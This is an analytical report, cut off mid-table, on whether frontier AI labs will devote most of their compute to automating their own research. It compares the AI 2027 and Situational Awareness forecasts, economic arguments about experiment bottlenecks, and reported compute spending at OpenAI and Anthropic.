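# Will frontier AI labs spend most of their compute on automating their own research?

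## The forecasts: AI 2027 and Situational Awareness

Companies that build the most advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have to divide their compute, the processing power of their specialised chips, between paying customers and their own research. Compute is scarce and expensive, and some forecasters expect research to take a growing share of it. They argue that once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, a company gains more by using its chips to build a better model than by selling access to the current one. Critics reply that a company needs revenue to pay for chips, and that rivals will pick up any customer it neglects. Whether the leading companies will spend most of their compute on automating their own research depends a good deal on what one counts as automating research.

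A company uses compute for training, experiments and inference. Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Pre-training does this on a very large body of text, and post-training then refines the model on particular skills. Experiments are test runs, mostly smaller ones, that show whether a research idea works. Inference means running a model after training. A company runs models to answer customers who use its chatbot, but it can also run them to write synthetic data, which is AI-made material for later training, or to do research by proposing ideas, writing code and interpreting results. Research automation, in the narrow sense, is the compute used to run models that do research.

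All these uses compete for the same hardware. When a company serves a customer, the chip holds the model's parameters and a record of the conversation in fast memory, and it reads both for every token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. Experiments also need fast memory and reading speed. The company can give the chip to a researcher later, but then the customer has to wait or another chip has to take over. Inference Magazine pointed out in *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* that every running copy of a digital researcher also uses compute the company could have used for experiments. If the copy's ideas are no better than those of the best human researcher, it makes sense to run no copies.

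### The compute table behind AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, that bets on using AI to speed up AI research and has superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by the end of 2027. Romeo Dean, one of the five authors, worked out the compute behind the story in *Compute Forecast* (2025). Dean estimated how a leading company, modelled on OpenAI, divided its compute in 2024 and projected the split to the last quarter of 2027. Dean measures compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the processing power of one Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2024. The shares below are Dean's, and the chip counts are those shares multiplied by Dean's totals.

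| Use of compute | Share, 2024 | Share, Q4 2027 | H100-equivalents, 2024 | H100-equivalents, Q4 2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 40% | 20% | 100,000 | 3,000,000 | 30x |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 22% | 50,000 | 3,300,000 | 66x |
| Experiments | 4% | 35% | 10,000 | 5,250,000 | 525x |
| Research automation | 1% | 6% | 2,500 | 900,000 | 360x |
| Customers | 33% | 13% | 82,500 | 1,950,000 | 24x |
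| Monitoring of AI output | 2% | 4% | 5,000 | 600,000 | 120x |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 250,000 | 15,000,000 | 60x |

In the narrow sense, which counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, the forecast share reaches 6% at the start of 2027 and stays there all year. With experiments included, the share rises from 5% in 2024 to 41% at the end of 2027, still less than half. Dean also gives a total for "internal" work that includes synthetic data. It starts at 25%, passes half in the second quarter of 2027 (51%), and ends at 63%. With training added, total research compute rises from 65% to 83%. By that measure, research already took most of the compute in 2024, when research automation amounted to employees trying out new models before release.

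Dean's wording makes these figures easy to confuse. One chart caption describes compute use as concentrating "towards research automation", while the text allocates only 5–10% to running the AIs. The 41% figure probably comes closest to what people mean by an automated research programme, since automated researchers are of little use without experiments to run. Even that figure somewhat overstates the effect of automation, because human researchers would have run some of the same experiments. Earlier models of AI progress, as described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), also treat experiment compute and automation compute as separate inputs.

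Dean expects research automation to stop at 6% of the company's compute because AI labour becomes abundant while experiments become the bottleneck. A chip is then more useful for testing the ideas already waiting than for running another AI researcher to add to them. The fleet is so large that Dean still expects 6% of it to support about 300,000 copies of the company's models in early 2027 and 600,000 by the end of the year, each writing 430 tokens a second by then. The company can also run fewer copies to make each one faster. On 1,000 of the specialised inference chips that Dean expects for 2027, it could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second.

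In the AI 2027 scenario, extra labour on its own speeds up research relatively little. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, which Kokotajlo and colleagues equate with 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in the methods for building AI, goes only four times faster. By September there are 300,000 copies of a successor that is better at AI research than any human and thinks at about 50 times human speed. Progress is then about 50 times faster, and AI 2027 says a shortage of compute for experiments keeps it from being faster still.

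The customer share falls from 33% to 13% for another reason. Dean expects the company to delay its releases in 2027 because its newest models are so productive inside the company. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain holds back Agent-2 in January 2027, citing its dangers, though it also wants to concentrate on its own research. In July the trailing American companies release models close to what OpenBrain had in January, and OpenBrain responds with Agent-3-mini, a version ten times cheaper to run, designed so that customers would not "bottleneck the internal workloads". AI 2027 therefore allows for competition, but it assumes that a cheap second-best model would be enough to meet it. If customers insisted on the best model, or used far more of the cheap one, it would be hard to keep the customer share at 13%.

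Customers get many more chips even as their share shrinks, because the company's total compute grows sixtyfold. Their compute rises in every period, from about 82,500 H100-equivalents to 2.16 million in the third quarter of 2027, before falling to 1.95 million in the last quarter. Dean's forecast depends on this growth because sales help pay for everything else. Annual revenue rises from $4 billion in 2024 to $140 billion in 2027, when compute costs $100 billion.

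Dean calls the projections of chip production and ownership informed, but describes the usage table as "a best guess not an informed forecast". The production projections have held up fairly well so far. Dean expected the world to have 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* put the figure at about 20 million sold and 16 million in operation. Even the usage table's 2024 figures are inferred from reports of OpenAI's computing costs. Dean checked the customer share against a remark by Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, that OpenAI was generating 100 billion words a day. Some entries do not follow from Dean's own rules. The rule for monitoring gives about 2% in 2024, which matches the table, but only 1% at the end of 2027, where the table has 4%. Inference Magazine gave a quite different split for an AI company, roughly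 60% for customers, 30% for training and 10% for experiments, and called its numbers extremely rough.

AI 2027's dates have slipped since publication. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that progress on measurable predictions had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. It calculated that, if this pace continued, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, without accounting for slower growth in training compute and staff. The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the group's expected dates slightly earlier. A delay would shift Dean's columns to later years but would not necessarily change the percentages in them.

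### Aschenbrenner's hundred million researchers

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued for a similar feedback loop in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected that by the end of 2027 AI could match the best human AI researchers. He thought their job was unusually easy to automate because it consists of reading papers, having ideas, coding experiments and interpreting results, all on a computer. In the chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, he estimated how many automated researchers could run on the chips of 2027.

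Aschenbrenner started from a fleet of tens of millions of A100-equivalents. The A100 is the predecessor of the H100 and has a third to a half of its power. Renting one cost about a dollar an hour, and a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens at OpenAI's price for GPT-4 Turbo at the time, three cents per thousand tokens. Thirty million A100s would therefore produce about a trillion tokens an hour. Aschenbrenner assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. At that rate, a trillion tokens an hour is equivalent to the thinking of about 170 million people, which he rounded to 200 million human-equivalents working day and night. If the company kept half the chips for experiments, it would still have 100 million human-equivalents, compared with the few hundred researchers at a leading lab at the time.

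The calculation assumes that a token from a much better model will cost about what a GPT-4 Turbo token cost in 2024. Aschenbrenner defended this by noting that GPT-4 had become cheaper to use than GPT-3 was at its launch. A larger gap for this report's question is that the calculation gives the whole fleet to AI researchers and their experiments, leaving nothing for customers. He offered it as "a simple plausibility demonstration", and it is better read as an upper limit on what the chips could do than as a prediction of how companies will use them. In another chapter, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he wrote that he expected inference to become "a strong majority of the GPUs" as AI products grow, and he pointed to Meta, which had only about 45,000 of its 350,000 H100s in its largest training clusters. In his account, revenue from those products persuades companies to pay for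 the next round of chips.

Aschenbrenner measured progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. If a better algorithm reaches the same performance with a tenth of the training compute, the company gains one order of magnitude of "effective compute", as if it had bought ten times as many chips. *I. From GPT-4 to AGI* estimated that algorithms improved by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, based on image-recognition models from 2012 to 2021 and a similar estimate for language models. At that rate, ten years of progress would add up to five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000. Aschenbrenner thought automated researchers could achieve this in a year or less. He separately counted gains from "unhobbling", which lets a model use abilities it already has through changes such as step-by-step reasoning or access to tools.

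Aschenbrenner thought the most important objection was that automated researchers would have no more compute for experiments than human ones, and might sit waiting for results. He accepted that a million times more research effort would not make progress a million times faster, but argued for a tenfold speedup. Most ideas can be tested at small scale, he wrote, and with the training clusters he expected, a company could run 100,000 experiments the size of GPT-4 in a year. Each gain in efficiency would also reduce the compute needed for later experiments. Automated researchers could check code at great length before running it, and colleagues at AI labs agreed with him that avoiding bugs and pointless runs would cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. A system that had studied every past experiment might also predict many results without running the experiments,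 as senior researchers already do for their interns.

These are reasonable grounds for expecting some saving, but the factor of ten is a judgement based partly on conversations. Aschenbrenner reported a strong counterargument from his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people inside the labs produce most of the progress at the frontier. Bradbury attributed this to the academics' lack of compute, in which case adding more minds would not help much. Aschenbrenner answered that far fewer academics are of comparable quality, that most had been working on other problems, and that they do not know what the labs know. He added that Google DeepMind was rumoured to have much more experiment compute than OpenAI but had not pulled far ahead. His reply shows that academia is a poor test case, but it does not establish how a lab would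 fare with a hundred million researchers and the same number of chips.

He also allowed for slower progress. The last tenth of a researcher's job might be hard to automate, in which case AI would speed up research 1.5 to 2 times in 2026–27, three times or more a year later, and ten times only in 2028–29. He estimated that algorithms had improved a hundredfold in four years while research staff at a leading lab grew perhaps tenfold, and concluded that a sudden millionfold increase in research effort would outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas for a long time. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rated three of the essays' eight main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and four as unresolved.

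The two forecasts involve about the same amount of AI labour. Dean's 600,000 copies, at 430 tokens a second each, produce about 0.93 trillion tokens an hour using 6% of one company's compute. That is close to the trillion an hour that Aschenbrenner got from an entire fleet. Dean's forecast needs less compute because it includes chips built for inference and models that have shrunk to a fifth of their earlier size without losing ability. If something like this happens, a company could run a huge number of AI researchers and still use most of its chips for other things.

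The two forecasts differ on how fast research speeds up and how much compute goes to customers. Dean forecasts algorithmic progress at 50 times its normal rate in the third quarter of 2027 and 2,000 times in the fourth, while Aschenbrenner argued for ten times. Dean expects the customer share of compute to fall to 13%. Aschenbrenner expected products to use most of the chips, at least in the years before AI can automate research, and never said how a company would divide them afterwards. Both consider compute for experiments the tightest limit on research, but the company in Dean's forecast responds by giving experiments 525 times as many chips as in 2024, while Aschenbrenner counted on AI researchers getting ten times as much out of each chip. Getting more out of each chip could leave customers with more chips, because research could need fewer, or with fewer, because each chip moved to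 research would be worth more. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) noted that, a year after Aschenbrenner wrote, it was still hotly debated whether limited compute for experiments would stall the feedback loop altogether.

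## The case against: broad automation pays more, and research needs more than AI labour

In AI 2027, OpenBrain moves its chips to research because it expects a better model to be worth more than sales of the current one. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett disputed that kind of reasoning in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), written for the research group Epoch AI. They agree that AI that could do all research and development (R&D) would add at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth, even if it were used for nothing else. But they think the same AI would be worth more doing ordinary work, and that AI companies will earn more by selling it for that purpose.

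### What research is worth to the economy

Erdil and Barnett start from American labour productivity, which grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Around half of that growth came from capital deepening, or more and better equipment for each worker. Another 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes only 0.2 points a year to privately funded R&D. Erdil and Barnett add about the same for public R&D, for a total of 0.4 points, or about 20% of productivity growth. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of known techniques explain much of the rest.

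The United States invests in capital and private R&D roughly in proportion to what each contributes to growth, spending about $5 trillion a year on capital and $1 trillion on R&D. Labour matters more than either. By Erdil and Barnett's figures, 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%, probably five times the effect of 1% more R&D, and employers spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for R&D. They also considered whether the statistics understate research, and found that even if R&D caused all growth in total factor productivity, its effect on output would be only half that of labour.

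Erdil and Barnett also argue that a firm has less reason to use its AI for R&D because most of the benefit goes to people outside the firm. Research also takes more than abstract reasoning. Of the 14 tasks that an occupational survey lists for medical scientists, they judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six, and for only one of the five most important. The others require laboratory work, coordination with colleagues or long and complicated projects. AI that can do all this can do most other jobs too, and they expect it to take over many routine jobs first.

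The medical scientist is a poor stand-in for the AI researcher, who works at a computer and handles no toxic materials. Readers who replied to the article gave more reasons to expect AI research to be automated early. AI researchers earn so much that replacing them could justify AI that is expensive to run. An occasional brilliant idea can make up for many bad ones in research, but not in surgery. Few regulations stand in the way, and AI companies know this job better than any other and have years of records of how their staff do it. These are good reasons to doubt the order in which Erdil and Barnett expect jobs to be automated, but a company that automated its research early could still find serving customers more profitable than research.

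### From the economy to one company

The growth figures measure what R&D is worth to the United States, but an AI company decides based on what research is worth to the company. Rivals copy good ideas, which lowers that value. But a company can keep a new method secret for a while and apply it to every chip it has. If the method halves the cost of running a model, it halves the cost of serving every customer. Research is also how the company makes its product. Dean estimates that OpenAI already used 65% of its compute for research, broadly defined, in 2024. The national ratio of capital spending to R&D is therefore a weak guide to how such a company will use its compute.

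A lead over rivals may be worth more than the immediate sales it brings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a 2025 essay quoted in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI systems can help make smarter ones. Some people who replied to Erdil and Barnett made the same point about countries, which may care more about military and technological power than about growth. One of the two answered critics by restating the thesis that automating R&D alone would raise economic output by less than automating labour broadly. Even if that is true, a company may still prefer to use its next chip for research.

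Commercial pressure is a more direct objection. Experiments bring in no money directly, and Inference Magazine pointed out that a company has to recover their cost from its profit margin on serving customers. Customers who are served badly can go elsewhere. In the short run, however, investors can cover the cost. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that investors' expectations finance AI labs' budgets more than current revenue does. An investor who believes in automated research might even prefer a company that neglects its customers for a year. But the money would be harder to raise if revenue stopped growing and the research had produced little.

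FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to AI 2027's timelines, doubted the scenario on commercial grounds from the start. Under the heading "Commercial Success May Trump the Race to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), it wrote that the scenario needs at least one leading lab to devote most of its resources to AI for internal use, and that it doubted many would. By Dean's table, the scenario needs this only if internal use includes experiments and synthetic data.

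FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (October 2025) reviewed the labs one by one and found that Anthropic was focused on speeding up research with coding agents, especially Claude Code. OpenAI had moved strongly towards consumers, with a video app and shopping features. Google DeepMind had not changed much, and xAI and Meta were focused on AI companions, social media and advertising. FutureSearch called this light evidence that a research-driven takeoff would come much later than in AI 2027.

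The review judged companies by their products and public remarks, which reveal little about how they use their chips. Claude Code, for example, is both a product and a research tool. The review's verdict on OpenAI is also out of date. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as reporting in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share cannot exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, and it could still be small. FutureSearch has also become less sure. Its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) moved its forecast for an AI that outperforms the best engineers at coding from 2032 to 2031. FutureSearch still thought commercial distractions were real, but asked whether they would slow development very much.

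### Training and inference

Erdil has a separate argument for expecting balance. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* starts from the fact that a company can get better answers either by training the model for longer or by using more compute each time the model answers, for instance by having it reason step by step or taking the best of many attempts. Each can partly replace the other. As a rule of thumb, a company that trains with ten times as much compute can run the model with about a tenth as much and get equally good answers.

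Suppose a company uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If it raises training to 10 units, it can cut inference to 10, and its total falls from 101 to 20. If it then raises training to 100, inference falls to 1 and the total is back at 101. The total is therefore lowest when training and inference use equal amounts of compute.

The exchange rate between training and inference compute can differ from one for one. If a company can save α orders of magnitude of inference compute by spending β more orders of magnitude on training, total compute is lowest when α times inference equals β times training, because a small shift in either direction then leaves the total unchanged. For example, if one extra order of magnitude of training saves two of inference, training should get two-thirds of the compute and inference one-third. For either to be ten times the size of the other,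 the exchange rate would have to be ten to one, and Erdil found no evidence for such a rate. He added that the known methods for making this trade might reach their limits, in which case inference could dominate, and that companies cannot predict customer demand exactly.

This argument protects customers' share of compute less than it seems to. Inference here includes use by the company's own AI researchers as well as by customers, and training excludes experiments. Dean's table for the end of 2027 allocates 20% of compute to training and 13% to customers. These shares are similar, as Erdil would expect, yet the company spends 83% of its compute on research in the broadest sense.

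### The limits of extra labour

Erdil and Barnett knew that AI research could be an exception to their argument because it contains a feedback loop. AI researchers find better algorithms, which let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. Progress that keeps accelerating this way without new chips is called a software intelligence explosion. Erdil and Barnett thought such an explosion would be about as likely as not if research needed only researchers. But research also needs experiments, and they expected the loop to stop early for lack of compute to run them.

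How early this happens depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At an elasticity of 0.7, a 10% rise in wages relative to the price of equipment leads firms to use about 7% more equipment per worker. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2014) estimated about 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, and Erdil and Barnett borrowed that figure because they knew of no good one for AI research. The version published in 2021 gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7.

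Economists often use a formula in which the elasticity stays constant. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is the pace of research, K is experiment compute, L is research labour (human and AI together), and σ is the elasticity. At σ = 1 the formula becomes Y = √(KL). The table shows the pace of research at five elasticities as labour grows and compute stays fixed, with Y, K and L all starting at 1. The first two elasticities are the ends of the manufacturing range. Tom Davidson, a defender of the feedback loop, thinks 0.83 is the lowest likely value for AI research, and 2.58 is an estimate from AI companies' data.

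| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | no ceiling |

With an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, ten times the labour makes research 2.4 times as fast, and no amount of labour can make it much more than five times as fast. There is no such limit if the elasticity is 1 or above.

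The equal weights are only illustrative, and the ceiling depends heavily on them. A researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini models, quoted by Inference Magazine, guessed that the programme would go about five times faster with ten times the compute. At an elasticity of 0.7, that guess implies a weight of about 0.8 on compute, which lowers the ceiling for unlimited labour from 5 to 1.7. A weight of 0.2 would raise it to about 43.

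The same shortage that limits AI researchers makes compute for experiments more valuable. With equal weights, an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and compute, and ten times the labour, one more researcher adds only 13% as much as at the start, while one more unit of experiment compute adds 3.5 times as much. With unlimited labour, the extra unit of compute adds about ten times as much. A company in that position would gain little from running more AI researchers and has a strong reason to find more chips for experiments, including some that now serve customers. AI 2027 gives experiments 35% of compute for much the same reason. Customers might also pay more by then, since AI that can do research can probably do a lot of their work too, and the company would have to compare the two gains. But the bottleneck is a much stronger argument against runaway progress than against moving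 chips from customers to research.

### Evidence from AI research

Davidson's reply for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), argued that figures from manufacturing are a poor guide to AI. In the data behind them, the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas automated research could multiply labour by many thousands. The data also cover increases in the number of workers, but not in their intelligence or speed. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around a new mix of inputs. AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

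Davidson also argued, as Aschenbrenner had, that better algorithms let a lab run more experiments on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models count. Davidson replied that algorithmic progress had not slowed over ten years, even though the number of such experiments the world could run had fallen because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. Partly from conversations with AI researchers, he thought it implausible that progress would hit a ceiling below ten times today's pace, and he thought the elasticity most likely lay between 0.83 and 1. In that range, compute makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. Even so, he put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at only 10–40%. He defined such an explosion as a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year on existing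 hardware.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity directly. They used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They estimated the elasticity from how much more compute per employee a company used when wages rose relative to the price of compute. The result was 2.58, which implies that labour can easily replace compute.

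They then accounted for the growing size of the largest models by using the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run as the input. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An estimate of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The two results differ because compute became much cheaper over the decade while frontier-sized experiments became more expensive.

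The data cannot show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warned that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also sensitive to how they priced compute. With a different pricing method it dropped to 0.89, which is just low enough for a ceiling to exist, though a very high one.

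Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called these findings inconclusive in September 2026. They suggested that labs give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, or at least ask managers how much faster their work would go with twice as much of each. Ho and Whitfill had argued earlier, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, that the debate rests on shakier data than most people realise.

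Another approach is to measure how much each improvement in AI helps with the next. Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, and calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the recent figure at about 9%, because Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since early 2025 and its engineers had reported that AI made them four times as productive. The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, but Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain from each point to rise. While it stays below 15%, a company needs more chips to keep speeding up, so it still needs customers or investors to pay for them.

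In October, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reached a less clear-cut result. In its model, AI must both become able to do more of the tasks in research and do them with less compute. An explosion requires the return on research to exceed 1 for each. The central estimates were 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, and both conditions held in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warned against reading that figure as a probability. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, and its elasticity of 0.61, borrowed from an earlier economic model, describes how well one research task can replace another. It therefore does not test the bottleneck that Erdil and Barnett had in mind.

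The model does point to a different shortage, of compute to run AI researchers. In 80% of the simulations, efficiency was the weaker of the two, which means that AI would learn to do new research tasks faster than the compute needed for each task fell. A company with a fixed number of chips would then have to spread them over more and more tasks. To get much more AI labour, it would have to give its AI researchers more than the 6% of its compute in Dean's forecast.

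## What the accounts show: how OpenAI and Anthropic divide their compute

Journalists, researchers and the companies have now published enough figures to check the first two years of Dean's compute table. These figures separate inference for customers from R&D, which covers training, experiments and synthetic data. This allows a check of total research compute, the broadest measure in Dean's table, but not of its parts.

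### OpenAI

Epoch AI reconstructed OpenAI's 2024 spending from documents that investors received that September, which The Information and the New York Times reported on. The documents put training at $3 billion, inference at $1.8 billion and research at $1 billion. OpenAI had amortised the research cost, spreading it over several years in its books, so Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the figure to $2 billion. It then combined research and training into $5 billion of R&D, because outsiders do not know how OpenAI distinguishes the two. With inference rounded to $2 billion, R&D took about 71% of the total.

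The assumption about amortisation makes little difference. The R&D share would be 69% with no adjustment and 77% with a three-year amortisation period. The documents also used projections for the last quarter of 2024, but Epoch AI found the totals plausible. OpenAI had revenue of about $3.7 billion that year and lost a lot of money, which is consistent with a compute bill of $6 billion or $7 billion.

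Only about a tenth of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. Epoch AI estimated the cost of each run separately. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Near the middle of those ranges, 70,000 chips running for 125 days at $2 an hour would cost $420 million, most of the $500 million total for final runs. The other $4.5 billion paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*).

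Dean's table gives a very different split for 2024, with 40% of compute going to training and only 4% to experiments. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending that year, and the rest of R&D took 64%. Some of that 64% was also training, since it includes unreleased models, and Dean may have counted large test runs as training. But if experiments already took much more than 4% in 2024, part of the 525-fold growth that Dean forecast for them comes from a starting figure that was too low. An experiment share of 35% at the end of 2027 would also be a smaller change from current practice than the table suggests.

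In 2025 OpenAI's compute spending shifted towards serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) put the split between R&D and inference at roughly even, again based on reported figures. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute that year, according to Epoch AI, or about $8 billion on each. R&D spending grew by about 60% from the year before, while inference spending quadrupled and accounted for about two-thirds of the total increase.

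Dean's table puts total research compute at 65% in 2024 and 68% in 2025, but the actual figures were about 71% and 50%. Dean was clearly wrong to expect a small rise, since the share fell by about 20 percentage points. This error counts less against the main forecast, a drop in the customer share in 2027, because that drop depends on models far better at research than OpenAI's were in 2025.

These figures may understate the miss. Microsoft itself runs OpenAI's models for products such as Copilot and its Azure cloud service, and OpenAI's compute bill presumably excludes this. Epoch AI estimated that including it would raise OpenAI's total compute by around 25%, and by 50% at most. An R&D share of 50% would then fall to 40%, or to a third at the upper limit. Whether to include it is debatable, since OpenAI gets some of the revenue but does not control the chips.

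OpenAI's research compute grew even as its share of the total fell. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million (90% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.19 million) at the end of 2025. It bases these estimates on the electrical capacity of OpenAI's data centres, which grew from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts over the two years. Dean's total of 250,000 for 2024 is very close to the average of the estimates for the start and end of that year. If research's share of the chips matched its share of spending, it had about 270,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 870,000 at the end of 2025.

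Growth on this scale matters more than the split for some of AI 2027's conclusions. OpenAI's compute has quadrupled each year. If it did so twice more, the company would have about 28 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, nearly twice the 15 million in Dean's forecast. Half of that, 14 million, would exceed the 12.45 million that Dean gives to research in the broadest sense, so OpenAI could match the forecast's research effort while still using half its chips for customers. Two more years of fourfold growth would be hard to achieve, but OpenAI has not lacked money so far. Greg Brockman, its president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. An even split would give research $25 billion, well above the company's entire compute bill for 2025.

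OpenAI's revenue does not yet cover its spending on compute. Its audited accounts for 2025 leaked through the writer Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified them. They show revenue of $13.07 billion and total costs of $34 billion, according to the summary in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Compute alone reportedly cost $16 billion. Investors covered the gap between revenue and total costs, as Cunningham and colleagues would expect.

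The comparison with Dean's table is also rough because Dean divided chips, while Epoch AI divided money, and a company can pay more for some chips than for others, especially if it needs them at short notice. Neither is the same as the amount of computing done. Denain and Wu point out that research tends to use chips less efficiently than a final training run does, because chips sit idle between experiments, while staff fix bugs, and after jobs fail. R&D can therefore account for a larger share of spending than of computing done. The 18-point gap in 2025 is probably too large for these differences to explain, but the six-point gap in 2024 could easily be noise.

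### Anthropic

For Anthropic's 2025 spending, Epoch AI again relied on The Information, which reported that the company had spent $4.1 billion on training its models and had revenue of $4.5 billion at a gross margin of 40%. Serving customers therefore cost 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion, all of which Epoch AI treated as inference compute. On these figures, research took about 60% of compute spending, ten percentage points more than at OpenAI.

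Epoch AI called its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative. They come from projections that Anthropic made in December 2025, and journalists' categories may not match accountants'. The research share was higher than 60% if the $4.1 billion left out experiments, or if the cost of serving customers included expenses other than compute. It was lower if the $4.1 billion included researchers' salaries.

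Better figures became available on October 26, 2026, when Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses were $8.945 billion and its revenue was $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The filing also breaks down the compute spending. Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that most of it went to R&D and an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers.

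Anthropic spent less than a third of its compute bill, or less than $3 billion, on serving customers. That is at most about 18 cents for each dollar customers paid. The equivalent figure for 2025, based on Epoch AI's estimate, is 60 cents. The two numbers come from different sources and may not cover the same costs, but the change is large. The drop helps explain how Anthropic could increase its revenue 14-fold in a year while still using most of its compute for research. The argument that customers will crowd out research depends on more sales requiring a larger share of the chips, which did not happen at Anthropic.

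As with OpenAI and Microsoft, the filing may leave out the compute that Amazon and Google use to sell access to Anthropic's models through their own cloud services. Epoch AI thought that including this compute would have raised Anthropic's total by roughly 25% at the end of 2025. If that still held in 2026, and the filing does leave this compute out, customers could account for up to 47% of the larger total.

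Anthropic's spending on compute, including compute for research, has fallen sharply relative to its revenue. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic’s S-1*, calculated that the company spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and $0.48 in the second quarter of 2026. Its compute costs quadrupled in the year to that quarter, but its revenue grew almost 15-fold, to $11.6 billion. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, its first in the six quarters that the filing covers, so in that quarter at least, its revenue covered the cost of research as well as the cost of serving customers.

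That changed in the third quarter. Revenue rose to $17 billion, but compute costs rose faster, from $5.6 billion to $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). The increase in compute costs equaled about 80% of the increase in revenue. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) noted that this included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, and that without those charges and stock-based pay the company had a margin of 15%. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter, a sign that competition for customers was limiting what Anthropic could charge.

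Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, published detailed accounts when they sold shares in January 2026. The table compares all four companies, counting only compute for R&D and for serving customers.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Customer compute | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
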